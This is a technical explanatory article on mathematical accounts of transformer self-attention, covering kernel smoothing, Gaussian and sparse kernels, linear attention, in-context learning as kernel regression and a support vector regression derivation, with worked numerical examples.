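# Mathematical accounts of transformer attention: kernels, support vectors, singular values, mixture models and differential equations

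## What self-attention computes

Transformers, the neural networks behind nearly all large language models, use self-attention to combine information from different parts of their input. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. Earlier translation networks mostly processed a sentence one position at a time and carried a running summary forward. The transformer dropped this recurrence and related every position directly to every other.

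Researchers have rederived the one-line formula for self-attention from several older theories. *Dynamical Kernel Attention* (2026) lists interpretations of attention as a probabilistic memory, a Gaussian mixture, an associative energy model, a Gaussian process and Nadaraya–Watson regression, a classical method that predicts by averaging nearby data. Other researchers have connected it to support vector machines, principal component analysis and the physics of interacting particles.

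### From text to queries, keys and values

A language model first splits its text into tokens, the elements of the input sequence. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) uses the example "My grandma makes the best apple pie." This sentence has 36 tokens if each character is a token and seven if each word is. In practice, models use common fragments such as "ing" or "pre", which are between characters and words in size.

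Each token in the vocabulary has an index that selects one column of a learned table of numbers. That column is the token's vector, which has 512 entries in the 2017 transformer. The model adds a second vector that depends on the token's position. Without this second vector, shuffling the tokens would only shuffle the outputs, so the network would ignore word order. Each layer then adds information to the token's vector.

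An attention layer multiplies each token vector x_i by three learned matrices to produce a query q_i = W_Q x_i, a key k_i = W_K x_i and a value v_i = W_V x_i. The layer resembles a lookup table with soft matches. It compares one token's query with every token's key, and the closeness of each match determines how much of the corresponding value enters the result.

### One attention head

For a sequence of N tokens, let the matrix Q hold the queries as its rows, K the keys and V the values, and let D be the length of a query or key. One attention head computes

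H = softmax(QKᵀ/√D) V.

The product QKᵀ holds the dot product of every query with every key, and these are the scores. The head divides each score by √D. The softmax then works on one row at a time: it exponentiates the scores and divides each by the row's total, so the weight that token i gives to token j is

A_ij = exp(q_i·k_j/√D) / Σ_m exp(q_i·k_m/√D).

The table A, called the attention matrix, has positive entries and each of its rows sums to 1, so the output for token i, h_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j, is a weighted average of the value vectors.

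Dividing by √D keeps the scores to a moderate size. If the components of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance D. Without the division, a typical score at D = 64, the length that Vaswani and colleagues used, is about 8 in size. Exponentiating such scores puts almost all the weight on one token, and the gradients used in training nearly vanish. Vaswani and colleagues suspected this effect but did not demonstrate it. Theorists often replace 1/√D with a general factor β, the inverse temperature. Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023) write in *A Mathematical Perspective on Transformers* that β in a real model reflects both 1/√D and the typical size of the query and key matrices.

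A small example of the arithmetic uses three tokens and a scale of 1 instead of √D. The queries are (1,0), (0,1) and (−1,0), the keys are (1,0), (0,1) and (2,0), and the values are the numbers 1, 0 and −1. Token vectors (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1) would give these numbers if the columns of W_Q were the three queries, the columns of W_K the three keys, and W_V the single row (1, 0, −1).

| Token | Query | Scores against the three keys | Exponentials | Attention weights | Output |
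|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1,0) | 1, 0, 2 | 2.718, 1, 7.389 | 0.245, 0.090, 0.665 | −0.42 |
| 2 | (0,1) | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 2.718, 1 | 0.212, 0.576, 0.212 | 0.00 |
| 3 | (−1,0) | −1, 0, −2 | 0.368, 1, 0.135 | 0.245, 0.665, 0.090 | 0.15 |

For token 1, the exponentials sum to 11.107. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives the three weights, and the output is 0.245 × 1 + 0.090 × 0 + 0.665 × (−1) = −0.42. Query 1 is identical to key 1, but key 3 gets e ≈ 2.7 times as much weight as key 1. This is because a dot product depends on the key's length as well as its direction, and key 3 is twice as long. The weights are also not symmetric. Token 3 has a weight of 0.665 in token 1's output, while token 1 has a weight of 0.245 in token 3's output.

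Changing β shows why physicists' language fits. At β = 2 the weights of token 1 become 0.117, 0.016 and 0.867, and its output falls to −0.75. At β = 0 every key gets a weight of one third and the output is 0. As β grows without limit, the weight on key 3 approaches 1 and the output approaches −1.

### The rest of the layer

A model that predicts the next token must not use later ones. A causal mask enforces this by setting the scores of later tokens to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights zero. With a mask, token 1 in the example would attend only to itself and output 1 instead of −0.42. Token 2 would average the values of tokens 1 and 2 with weights 0.269 and 0.731.

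Transformers run several heads in parallel, each with its own matrices, and another learned matrix combines their outputs. The 2017 model had eight heads of 64 dimensions each. The residual connection then adds the combined output to each token's input vector. Layer normalization rescales each token vector to keep its size under control; some designs apply it before attention and others after. A small two-layer network, the feed-forward block, then transforms each token vector separately. Rigollet (2025) points out in *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* that tokens interact only in the attention step.

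Current models generally keep the formula but share or compress the keys and values. The LLM Architecture Gallery's *Attention Mechanism Distribution* covers 101 model cards. In 65 of them, the model shares keys and values among groups of query heads or uses a close variant of this scheme, and in 24 it compresses the keys and values. Only three use the classic version, with separate keys and values for every head, and one has no self-attention.

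Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, classified 26 of 58 releases as hybrids, which mix mechanisms, such as softmax attention in some layers and a compressed running state in others. All eleven leading open-weight models they compared in September 2026 still retrieve individual tokens. Most sparse methods in their survey limit which keys a query can reach, then apply the same softmax to the rest. An analysis of the softmax formula is therefore still relevant to today's models, though in many hybrids it does not apply to a large share of the layers.

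### Kernels, feature maps and dual forms

Much of the theory of attention uses vocabulary from kernel methods, a branch of machine learning. A kernel is a function that scores the similarity of two points. Hofmann, Schölkopf and Smola (2008), in *Kernel Methods in Machine Learning*, require the score to equal the inner product of the two points' feature vectors, and they call the function that maps a point to its feature vector the feature map.

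The squared dot product is a simple kernel. The points (1,2) and (3,1) have a dot product of 5, so their kernel score is 25. The matching feature map sends a point (a,b) to (a², ab, ba, b²), so the two points become (1,2,2,4) and (9,3,3,1), and their inner product is 9 + 6 + 6 + 4 = 25. The kernel gives the same number without constructing the longer vectors.

That shortcut matters for attention because the exponential of a dot product is also a kernel. If t is the dot product, its exponential is 1 + t + t²/2 + t³/6 + …, where every coefficient is positive and each power of t has its own feature map. Combining these maps gives an infinitely long feature vector, which no computer could store, but the exponential can be computed in one line of code.

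The Gram matrix of a set of points contains the kernel score for every pair. A kernel is positive definite if it is symmetric and its Gram matrix K satisfies Σ c_i c_j K_ij ≥ 0 for every choice of points and coefficients c. Hofmann and colleagues show that these are exactly the kernels that have a feature map. For the three example keys, the Gram matrix of the exponential kernel has rows (2.72, 1, 7.39), (1, 2.72, 1) and (7.39, 1, 54.60). The first two rows match the exponentials in the worked table because queries 1 and 2 equal keys 1 and 2, but the third does not because query 3 differs from key 3. In a trained model W_Q and W_K generally differ, so a table of exponentiated attention scores is usually not a Gram matrix, even though the exponential kernel is positive definite.

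*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions that a classical kernel is a fixed function of the inputs, whereas attention compares hidden states that already contain information from earlier text. The similarity between two words therefore depends on the sentence and the layer.

Kernel methods also rely on writing one optimization problem in two equivalent ways. Suppose the task is to find the smallest weight vector w whose dot product with the data point (1,1) equals 2. The primal form minimizes half the squared length of w over its two entries. The minimum is 1, at w = (1,1). The dual form has one coefficient α for the one data point and maximizes 2α − α². The maximum is also 1, at α = 1, and the weights are w = α(1,1). At a new point (3,0), the primal prediction is w·(3,0) = 3. The dual prediction is α times the kernel score between the data point and the new point, which is also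 3.

The dual form is useful when the feature vectors are infinitely long, because there are then infinitely many primal weights but still only one dual coefficient per data point. For a large class of problems that fit data while keeping the weights small, the best solution is a sum over data points of each point's coefficient times its kernel score with the new point. Hofmann and colleagues present this result as the representer theorem. An attention output is similarly a sum over keys of a score times a value. *A Primal-Dual Framework for Transformers and Neural Networks* (Nguyen, Ho and colleagues, 2024) builds on this similarity by treating the keys as data points and the value vectors as dual coefficients.

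### Which object each account describes

Most of the accounts describe what a single layer computes once its weights are fixed. In the example, they offer competing explanations of how 0.245, 0.090 and 0.665 lead to −0.42. "Attention as kernel smoothing" treats the output as a similarity-weighted average, "Attention as support vector regression" treats it as the prediction of a regression fitted to the keys, and "Attention as singular value decomposition" treats it as a set of coordinates along the main directions of the data. "Attention as inference in a Gaussian mixture model" treats the weights as the probabilities that each of three sources produced the query.

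The differential equation account, in "Layers as time steps of a differential equation", describes how the token vectors change from layer to layer. Because of the residual connection, a layer maps the tokens X to X + F(X), where F(X) is what the layer adds. A numerical solver advances a differential equation by one time step in the same way, so the layer number corresponds to time. In the example, this would mean adding the outputs to the three token vectors, recomputing the queries and keys from the new positions, and repeating the process.

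In "Training as a search for the maximum margin between tokens", the weights change. Suppose the training objective rewards a large output for token 1. Only key 1 has a positive value, so training will tend to raise the score of query 1 against key 1 relative to the other two. The maximum-margin solution is the smallest set of weights that separates the chosen token from the rest by a fixed gap. This account and the regression account both use the term "support vectors", but for different problems. The regression treats the keys of one sequence as the data points and solves a new problem for every sequence. The margin result concerns matrices that the model learns over all of training and then uses for every sequence.

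### Identities and predictions

Some statements about attention only rewrite the formula. For example, a head averages its values with weights proportional to an exponential kernel, whatever the queries, keys and values are, even in a network with random weights. Because such an identity always holds, no experiment could contradict it, and it gives no information about what training does.

Teo and Nguyen (2024), in *Unveiling the Hidden Structure of Self-Attention via Kernel Principal Component Analysis*, derive the exact softmax formula from kernel principal component analysis. Principal component analysis finds the orthogonal directions along which a set of points varies most, and the kernel version does the same for their feature vectors. Teo and Nguyen apply it to the keys and project a query onto the resulting directions. The match with softmax is an identity, but the derivation also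 predicts what the value vectors must be.

One of its requirements is that the values sum to zero when each is multiplied by the total of its key's row in the Gram matrix of the keys. In the example, the row totals are 11.1, 4.7 and 63.0 and the values are 1, 0 and −1, so the sum is 11.1 + 0 − 63.0 = −51.9. The head's output for token 1, −0.42, is therefore not a projection onto a principal component of its keys.

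To cover ordinary attention, Teo and Nguyen relax the requirement and let the model learn its values through W_V. They argue separately that training brings the learned values to the ones the derivation specifies, and they tested this on a small image classifier. This claim is empirical and could still fail in other models.

Theorems about simplified transformers need similar care when applied to trained ones. Geshkovski and colleagues set W_Q, W_K and W_V all equal to the identity matrix, drop the feed-forward block and keep every token on the surface of a sphere. They prove that under those conditions, in three or more dimensions, the tokens eventually gather at a single point from almost every starting position. The proof covers only that model, and gathering in a trained transformer remains a prediction. They looked for the effect in a trained language model by measuring how closely the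 token vectors of a Wikipedia paragraph align at successive layers.

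## Attention as kernel smoothing

### The Nadaraya–Watson estimator

Kernel smoothing predicts the value at a new point by averaging the values at known points, with more weight on the nearby ones. Nadaraya and Watson each published the standard estimator in 1964. For known points k_1, …, k_N with values v_1, …, v_N, the estimate at a new point q is

v̂(q) = Σ_j K(q, k_j) v_j / Σ_m K(q, k_m),

where K is the kernel.

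The formula comes from the conditional mean ∫ v p(q, v) dv / p(q), which is the best prediction of v at q under squared error. The densities p are unknown, but a kernel density estimate can approximate them by putting a small bump of probability around each known point and averaging the bumps. This turns p(q) into (1/N) Σ_j K(q, k_j). The estimate of the joint density multiplies each of these bumps by a symmetric bump around v_j, whose mean is v_j, so the numerator becomes (1/N) Σ_j K(q, k_j) v_j. The factors of 1/N cancel, which leaves Σ_j K(q, k_j) v_j / Σ_j K(q, k_j).

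The same ratio is also a weighted least-squares estimate, the single number c that minimizes Σ_j K(q, k_j)(v_j − c)², as setting the derivative to zero shows. This requires only that the scores be nonnegative with a positive sum, so K can be asymmetric and need not be positive definite.

The estimator equals the output of one attention head when K(q, k) = exp(q·k/√D). In the three-token example, token 1's output of −0.42 minimizes the weighted sum of squared errors from the values 1, 0 and −1, with weights 2.718, 1 and 7.389.

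*Supervised Learning with In-Context Prediction* (2025) contrasts the classical Gaussian smoother, which uses only the geometric distance between data points, with attention, which learns its similarity measure from the responses it has to predict. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) treats attention's exponential kernel as one of many possible kernels, each with its own notion of similarity and locality.

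### The four parts of an attention function

Tsai, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Transformer Dissection*, turned this observation into a general definition. For a query token x_q and a set S of tokens, their attention function is

Σ_{x_k ∈ M(x_q, S)} [ k(x_q, x_k) / Σ_{x_k′ ∈ M(x_q, S)} k(x_q, x_k′) ] v(x_k).

It has four parts:

- The feature space is the set to which the tokens belong. For text, a token is a pair of a content vector f and a position vector t. For images, the position has a height and a width.
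- The kernel k is any nonnegative score. The 2017 transformer uses exp(W_Q x_q · W_K x_k/√D), so the query and key matrices belong to the kernel.
- The value function v produces the numbers to average, normally W_V x_k.
- The filtering function M selects the tokens that take part in the average. With a causal mask, it returns the query token and everything before it.

Tsai and colleagues drop standard kernel theory's requirements that a kernel be symmetric and positive definite. Their definition covers many designs that look different in code. For example, Transformer-XL adds stored tokens from earlier text to the set of tokens each query can attend to, and the Sparse Transformer shrinks that set.

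### A Gaussian kernel and the length of the key

A dot product is not a distance, but completing the square shows the distance inside it. Since |q − k|² = |q|² + |k|² − 2q·k,

q·k = ½|q|² + ½|k|² − ½|q − k|².

After exponentiation, the sum of three terms becomes a product of three factors. The factor that depends on |q|² is the same for every key, so it cancels when the softmax divides by the row's total. The remaining weights are

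A_ij = w_j exp(−|q_i − k_j|²/2√D) / Σ_m w_m exp(−|q_i − k_m|²/2√D), with w_j = exp(|k_j|²/2√D).

Softmax attention is a Gaussian kernel times a factor w_j that grows exponentially with the squared length of the key. The Gaussian's width h, or bandwidth, satisfies h² = √D. Santos, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* that the usual scaling fixes this width at D^(1/4), about 2.8 for 64-dimensional keys.

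In the worked example, the keys (1,0) and (0,1) each have a factor of e^½ ≈ 1.65, and the key (2,0) has a factor of e² ≈ 7.39. Removing these factors changes the weights and outputs considerably.

| Token | Attention weights | Output | Plain Gaussian weights | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.245, 0.090, 0.665 | −0.42 | 0.506, 0.186, 0.307 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.212, 0.576, 0.212 | 0.00 | 0.254, 0.690, 0.057 | 0.20 |
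| 3 | 0.245, 0.665, 0.090 | 0.15 | 0.263, 0.715, 0.022 | 0.24 |

Query 1 coincides with key 1, so the plain Gaussian gives key 1 the most weight and the output is positive. The extra length of key 3 reverses the output's sign. A long key raises its token's weight for every query, which "Attention as inference in a Gaussian mixture model" interprets as a prior.

*DiScoFormer* (Ilin, Sushko and Krishna, 2026) proves this identity for scores of the form yᵀBx, where B is any positive semi-definite matrix (symmetric, with zᵀBz never negative) and zᵀBz replaces the squared length. The vectors y and x can have any length, whereas earlier statements required unit length. If y and x are the queries and keys and B is the identity divided by √D, the result covers every softmax head. If they are the token vectors, B must equal W_QᵀW_K/√D, which is generally not symmetric in a trained model. The section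 "Whether the accounts of a single layer contradict one another" covers the dispute over that asymmetry.

The weights are purely Gaussian when all the keys have the same length under B, whatever the lengths of the queries. Ilin and colleagues also show how to remove the factor when key lengths vary, by giving the head each token's squared length as an additional input. The head needs this input because a linear map of a key cannot produce its squared length. In the example, the keys become (1,0,−½), (0,1,−½) and (2,0,−2), and query 1 becomes (1,0,1). The scores are then ½, −½ and 0, and the softmax returns the Gaussian weights 0.506, 0.186 and 0.307.

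They then trained a four-layer transformer with about 800,000 parameters to estimate the density of random Gaussian mixtures, and the gradient of the log-density, from samples. The first layer's attention, averaged over its heads, closely matched a normalized Gaussian kernel. Individual heads varied, with some favoring nearby points, at least one favoring distant points, and others favoring particular directions. A head that favors distant points still computes a weighted average, but it is not a local smoother.

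A larger version of the network also beat the classical method, with a mean squared error on the gradient of 0.167 in 100 dimensions, against 1.090 for a kernel estimate with the best fixed width. The trained network therefore computes a better estimate than the single-kernel one that one attention block can represent exactly.

### Experiments with other kernels

If attention is a smoother, it should also work with other kernels. Tsai and colleagues tested four kernels on German-to-English translation (the IWSLT'14 dataset) and on predicting the next word of Wikipedia text (WikiText-103). They scored translation by BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation, and prediction by perplexity, for which lower is better. They ran each kernel both with separate matrices W_Q and W_K and with a single shared matrix, which makes the kernel symmetric.

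| Kernel, for projected vectors q and k | BLEU, separate | BLEU, shared | Perplexity, separate | Perplexity, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, q·k | did not converge | did not converge | did not converge | did not converge |
| Polynomial, (q·k)² | 32.72 | 32.43 | 25.91 | 26.25 |
| Exponential, exp(q·k/√D) | 33.98 | 33.78 | 24.10 | 24.01 |
| Gaussian, exp(−\|q − k\|²/√D) | 34.26 | 34.14 | 24.13 | 24.21 |

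They attribute the linear kernel's failure to negative scores, which a smoother does not allow. In the worked example, token 3 has scores of −1, 0 and −2, which sum to −3. Dividing by the sum gives weights of ⅓, 0 and ⅔, so the key that points furthest away from the query gets the most weight.

The polynomial kernel avoids negative scores but gives a key and its opposite the same score. The exponential and Gaussian kernels, which have infinitely long feature vectors, did best. The Gaussian kernel performed about as well as the exponential despite having no key-length factor, so the factor seems to matter little on these tasks when the model is trained without it.

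Sharing the matrix lowered BLEU by at most 0.3 and raised perplexity by at most 0.34, and with the exponential kernel it slightly improved perplexity. Each score is the test result of whichever of five training runs did best on validation data, with no measure of spread, so gaps of 0.1 or 0.2 are weak evidence of a difference.

Position made a bigger difference. The 2017 transformer adds the position vector t to the content vector f before it computes any scores. Expanding the dot product of two such sums gives four terms: content with content, position with position, and two cross terms that compare content with position. Tsai and colleagues argue that content and position are different spaces and multiply two kernels instead:

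k = exp(W_F f_q · W_F f_k/√D) × exp(W_T t_q · W_T t_k/√D).

Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so the score is a content match plus a position match, with no cross terms.

| How position enters the kernel | BLEU | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of content and position vectors | 33.98 | 30.97 |
| Learned table indexed by relative distance | 34.12 | 27.56 |
| Product with an asymmetric position kernel (Transformer-XL) | 33.62 | 24.10 |
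| Product of two symmetric kernels | 34.71 | 24.28 |

The symmetric product had the best BLEU score and nearly the best perplexity, with a third fewer attention parameters than Transformer-XL's kernel. Keeping position out of the value function improved results in all four designs, but only by 0.04 to 0.30 BLEU and 0.08 to 0.47 perplexity.

Removing position information from the whole translation model lowered BLEU from 34.71 to 14.47, but removing it from just the decoder's masked self-attention lowered BLEU only to 34.49. The filtering function explains the difference, because under a causal mask the first token averages over one token, the second over two, and so on, which provides information about order. This was not enough for next-word prediction, where perplexity rose from 24.28 to 30.92 without position vectors.

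### Linear attention from a finite feature map

Softmax attention scores every query against every key, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the work. A kernel with a finite feature map Φ avoids this. *Linear Log-Normal Attention with Unbiased Concentration* (Nahshan, Kampeas and Haleva, 2023) gives the derivation that most such designs share.

The starting point is the smoother with K(q, k) = Φ(q)·Φ(k):

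h_i = Σ_j [Φ(q_i)·Φ(k_j)] v_j / Σ_m Φ(q_i)·Φ(k_m).

Φ(q_i) does not depend on j, so it can move outside both sums:

h_i = Φ(q_i)ᵀ [Σ_j Φ(k_j) v_jᵀ] / ( Φ(q_i)ᵀ [Σ_m Φ(k_m)] ).

Neither bracket contains the query, so the model can compute both in a single pass over the tokens and reuse them for every query.

The squared dot product from the previous section has the feature map (a², ab, ba, b²). The example keys become (1,0,0,0), (0,0,0,1) and (4,0,0,0), and their values are 1, 0 and −1. The sum of features times values is (−3,0,0,0), and the sum of features is (5,0,0,1). Query 1 has features (1,0,0,0). Its dot products with the two sums are −3 and 5, so its output is −3/5 = −0.6. Scoring the keys one by one gives scores of 1, 0 and 4, which lead to the same output, (1 − 4)/5.

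Suppose a text has 100,000 tokens and the keys, values and features all have 64 entries. One softmax attention head needs about 1.3 trillion multiplications to compute its scores and averages. The factored version needs 4,096 multiplications per token to add to the first bracket and another 4,096 to read from it, or about 0.8 billion in total. With a causal mask, the brackets become running totals that the model updates after each token, and their size doesn't depend on the length of the text.

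"Linear attention" is named for its computation, which grows linearly with sequence length. The kernel does not have to be linear, and Φ usually has to be nonnegative to avoid the negative scores described above.

The exponential kernel has no finite feature map, so designers either approximate it or choose another kernel. Nahshan and colleagues list the main options. Linear Transformers use a smoothed version of max(0, x), Performers use exponential features, and RFA uses sines and cosines to approximate the Gaussian kernel.

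They also report that linear attention typically does worse than softmax, and they link the gap to how sharply the weights can concentrate. With the squared kernel, for example, doubling the query's length multiplies every squared score by 4, so the weights do not change and key 3 keeps 0.8. Under softmax, doubling the length is the same as setting β to 2, and it raises key 3's weight from 0.665 to 0.867. The query's length by itself can therefore make a softmax head more or less selective from one query to the next, but it has no such effect on a head with the squared kernel. "Whether better benchmark scores support an account" compares the trained models.

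### Sparse attention from kernels with a cutoff

The Gaussian kernel is positive everywhere, so every token in a long text gets some weight. Statisticians also use compact kernels, which are exactly zero beyond a certain distance. The Epanechnikov kernel, for example, is 1 − |q − k|²/h² within distance h and zero outside it. Santos and colleagues show that several sparse replacements for softmax are smoothers with kernels of this type if queries and keys have unit length.

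When q and k have unit length, |q − k|² = 2 − 2q·k. The Epanechnikov kernel then equals the positive part of (2/h²)q·k + 1 − 2/h², which is a linear function of the score with negative values set to zero. Dividing each kernel value by the sum over all keys gives an attention rule called normalized ReLU. The rule is undefined when no key lies within distance h of the query, because it then divides zero by zero.

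The kernel width can depend on the scores. Sparsemax, an existing alternative to softmax, subtracts a threshold τ from every score, sets negative results to zero and chooses τ so that the rest sum to 1. For three keys with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the threshold is 0.35 and the weights are 0.55, 0.45 and 0, whereas softmax gives 0.425, 0.384 and 0.191. The matching kernel width satisfies h² = 2 − 2τ = 1.3. The third key's squared distance from the query is 1.8, so it falls outside the kernel and gets zero weight.

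Raising the Epanechnikov kernel to a power r gives the α-entmax family of attention rules, with α = 1 + 1/r. The case r = 1 is sparsemax. As r goes to infinity, α approaches 1 and the rule approaches softmax, whose kernel is Gaussian. Keeping only the k highest scores before the softmax corresponds to a Gaussian kernel cut off at the k-th nearest key.

These kernels need not be positive definite, because a weighted average requires only nonnegative scores. They can therefore smooth even if they lack the feature map that linear attention needs.

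A cutoff can also apply to position. In *Attention on the Sphere*, Bonev, Rietmann and colleagues (2025) write attention as an integral over the globe and multiply the exponential kernel by a function that is 1 within a fixed distance of the query's location and 0 elsewhere. The amount of computation then grows with the number of grid points times the neighborhood size, rather than with the square of the number of grid points.

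Points on a latitude–longitude grid are closer together near the poles, so approximating the integral with a plain sum counts polar regions too heavily. Bonev and colleagues correct this by weighting each point by the area it represents.

### In-context learning as kernel regression

Language models can learn a task from examples in the prompt without any change to their weights. A prompt might contain several film reviews, each labeled positive or negative, followed by one without a label. This in-context learning could work like kernel smoothing, with the model comparing the unlabeled review to the earlier ones and averaging their labels, counting similar reviews more heavily.

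Han, Wang and colleagues (2023) proved a theorem in support of this idea in *Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression*. They model the training text with hidden Markov models, random processes that move between hidden states and emit a token at each step. They assume that separators in the prompt mark the start of a new sample and that tasks differ enough to tell apart. Under these conditions, the ideal Bayesian prediction of the next label approaches a kernel regression on the example labels as the number of examples n grows. Part of the error shrinks roughly as 1/√n, while the rest does not shrink and depends on how far the task's text differs from the training text.

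The theorem describes ideal prediction, not what a transformer computes. Its kernel is an inner product of features rather than an exponential, and Han and colleagues call the analogy with attention loose.

Their evidence about real models comes from GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters and 448 attention heads. For each head, they averaged the examples' labels using the head's weights on those examples, then checked whether the result matched the model's own answer. On a film-review task, the best head matched 89.2% of the answers. On five other tasks, the best head for each task matched between 63% and 84%, and a single head used for all tasks matched between 62% and 74%.

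Several facts weaken this evidence. The best of 448 heads will look good partly by chance, and on a task with two labels random guesses would match about half the answers. Han and colleagues also did not remove or alter the heads to see whether the model's answers changed.

The results for MNLI, a task about whether one sentence follows from another, are also inconsistent. Label averages from the best head reached 97.4% accuracy, while the model itself reached 38.3%. Two sets of answers to the same questions with those accuracies can agree on at most 41% of them, but the reported agreement is 63%.

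The account explains some known behavior. Choosing examples similar to the test question helps, as it would for a smoother with a narrow kernel. Changing the set of labels in the examples hurts, because the output is an average of those labels. However, Han and colleagues acknowledge that the account does not explain why the order of the examples matters or why models tolerate random labels. A kernel that includes position, as in Tsai and colleagues' definition, could make the output depend on order, but the theorem does not derive such a kernel.

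Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning on Structured Manifolds*, constructed a transformer that computes the Nadaraya–Watson estimate exactly. Its early layers calculate the squared distance from the new point to each example in the prompt, and its last layer applies a softmax to the negatives of these distances. The same weights work for any function the examples come from.

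They also bounded the squared error of transformers trained on many such tasks. With enough tasks, the error falls with the prompt length n roughly as n^(−2α/(2α+d)), where α measures the smoothness of the function and d is the number of dimensions in which the data really vary. For α = 1, halving the error takes a prompt four times as long when d = 2 and 64 times as long when d = 10.

To see whether training finds this solution, they trained transformers on 50,000 smooth functions on a sphere and compared the last layer's attention with a Gaussian kernel. The average correlation was 0.86 with 4 examples in the prompt, 0.75 with 8, 0.69 with 16 and 0.67 with 32. The result for 4 examples is weak evidence, because the correlation is over only four points and its average p-value was 0.14. The decline with longer prompts may be partly an artifact, because the comparison used a Gaussian of fixed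 width, but the best width in their error analysis shrinks as the prompt grows.

A further test on GPT-2 plotted one head's attention scores for five sentences from highest to lowest. The plot is weak evidence about kernels, because any numbers sorted this way slope downward.

*In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) names two other explanations of in-context learning: implicit Bayesian inference and gradient descent during the forward pass. The Bayesian explanation is compatible with kernel regression, since Han and colleagues derive one from the other. Gradient descent is also close to kernel regression.

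Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax ≥ Linear*, start a classifier at zero weights and take one gradient step on the n labeled examples in the prompt. The class scores for a new point x are then (η/n) Σ_i y_i K(x_i, x), up to a constant that does not affect the prediction. Here η is the step size, K is the kernel, and y_i is a vector with a 1 for the correct class and zeros elsewhere. For inputs of unit length, softmax attention computes the same sum with a Gaussian kernel of width σ and a step size proportional to 1/Σ_i exp(x_i·x/σ²), so the step is smaller when many examples lie near the new point.

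That sum is a constant times the Nadaraya–Watson average of the labels. For a single layer in this setting, averaging the labels and taking one gradient step are therefore the same calculation, and the output can't be used to tell them apart. Dragutinović and colleagues trained one-layer models on an artificial classification task, and the models' predictions closely tracked those of the gradient step. On harder versions of the task, softmax attention performed better than attention without a softmax, due to both the shape of the kernel and the varying step size.

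*Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) connects in-context learning to kernel ridge regression. It proves that linear attention over the examples in a prompt can carry out this regression exactly if the attention matrices stay fixed and only the final readout is trained. Unlike a kernel smoother, ridge regression accounts for overlap among the examples. Suppose a prompt contains one example with value 1 twice and another with value −1 once, all equally similar to the new point. The smoother counts the duplicate and predicts ⅓, while ridge regression with a very small penalty predicts 0.

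*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) shows that a kernel machine with fixed features can also solve in-context linear regression. As its training set grows, it first learns the average of the training tasks, then learns to use the prompt to correct that average toward the current task. In-context learning therefore does not require a learned similarity between examples, so a language model's ability to do it is not in itself evidence that its attention heads have learned a kernel.

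## Attention as support vector regression

A kernel smoother averages the given values at the known points. Support vector regression is given target outputs at those points and solves for a coefficient at each one so that its predictions come close to the targets. Nguyen and colleagues derive the attention formula from a support vector regression in which the value vectors are the coefficients.

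### How support vector regression works

Smola and Schölkopf (2004), in *A tutorial on support vector regression*, describe the goal as a function that stays within a tolerance ε of every target and is otherwise as flat as possible. For a function f(x) = w·Φ(x) + b, flat means that the weight vector w is short. Errors smaller than ε cost nothing. Because a flat function may miss some targets by more than ε, each point also has two slack variables, ξ_j and ξ̃_j, which measure how far the prediction falls beyond the tolerance on the low side and on the high side. The problem is to minimize

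½|w|² + C Σ_j (ξ_j + ξ̃_j)

subject to y_j − f(x_j) ≤ ε + ξ_j, f(x_j) − y_j ≤ ε + ξ̃_j, and ξ_j, ξ̃_j ≥ 0.

The constant C sets the price of errors beyond the tolerance. To solve the problem, one attaches a multiplier to each constraint, α_j to the first and α̃_j to the second, and adds the weighted constraints to the cost. The result is the Lagrangian, and its derivatives are zero at the optimum. With c_j = α_j − α̃_j, this gives three conditions:

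- From w: w = Σ_j c_j Φ(x_j).
- From b: Σ_j c_j = 0.
- From the slack variables: −C ≤ c_j ≤ C.

Substituting the first condition into f gives a weighted sum of kernels centered on the data points, f(x) = Σ_j c_j K(x_j, x) + b. The coefficients maximize the dual objective Σ_j y_j c_j − ε Σ_j |c_j| − ½ Σ_ij c_i c_j K(x_i, x_j).

A point whose prediction is strictly within the tolerance has a coefficient of zero, so it drops out of the sum. The remaining points are called support vectors, a term that has a different meaning in "Training as a search for the maximum margin between tokens". If a support vector's coefficient is strictly between −C and C, its prediction is exactly ε from the target. If the prediction is more than ε from the target, the coefficient is C or −C.

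The earlier one-point example shows these effects. The data point is (1,1), the target is 2 and there is no bias. An exact fit requires a coefficient of 1. With ε = 0.5, the prediction only has to reach 1.5, so the coefficient falls to 0.75. If C is also 0.5, the coefficient is capped at 0.5, the prediction is 1, and the slack is 0.5.

### From the regression to an attention head

Nguyen and colleagues first presented their derivation at a machine learning conference in 2023. They use the keys k_1, …, k_N of one sequence as the data points, each with a target vector y_j, and fit the function

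f(x) = W Φ(x)/h(x) + b,

where h(x) is a positive number that rescales the features. Each entry of the output has its own row of W and its own regression. The steps are the same as above, with Φ(k_j)/h(k_j) as the features of a data point. The derivative with respect to W gives

W = Σ_j c_j Φ(k_j)ᵀ/h(k_j),

where c_j is now a vector with one coefficient per output entry. Substituting this into f and defining v_j = c_j/h(k_j) gives

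f(x) = Σ_j [Φ(x)·Φ(k_j)/h(x)] v_j + b.

Two choices turn this into softmax attention. The first is h(x) = Σ_m Φ(x)·Φ(k_m), which makes the weights sum to 1. The second is to let Φ be the infinite-dimensional feature map of the exponential kernel. Φ(x) has one entry for each list of whole numbers n_1, …, n_D ≥ 0, equal to the product over i of (x_i/D^(1/4))^(n_i)/√(n_i!). This gives Φ(x)·Φ(k) = exp(x·k/√D). Evaluating f at a query with b = 0 then gives the output of an attention head. A query only needs the same dimension as the keys, so this version of the derivation does not require W_Q = W_K.

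In the three-token example, h at the keys equals the row totals 11.1, 4.7 and 63.0. The values 1, 0 and −1 therefore correspond to regression coefficients of 11.1, 0 and −63.0.

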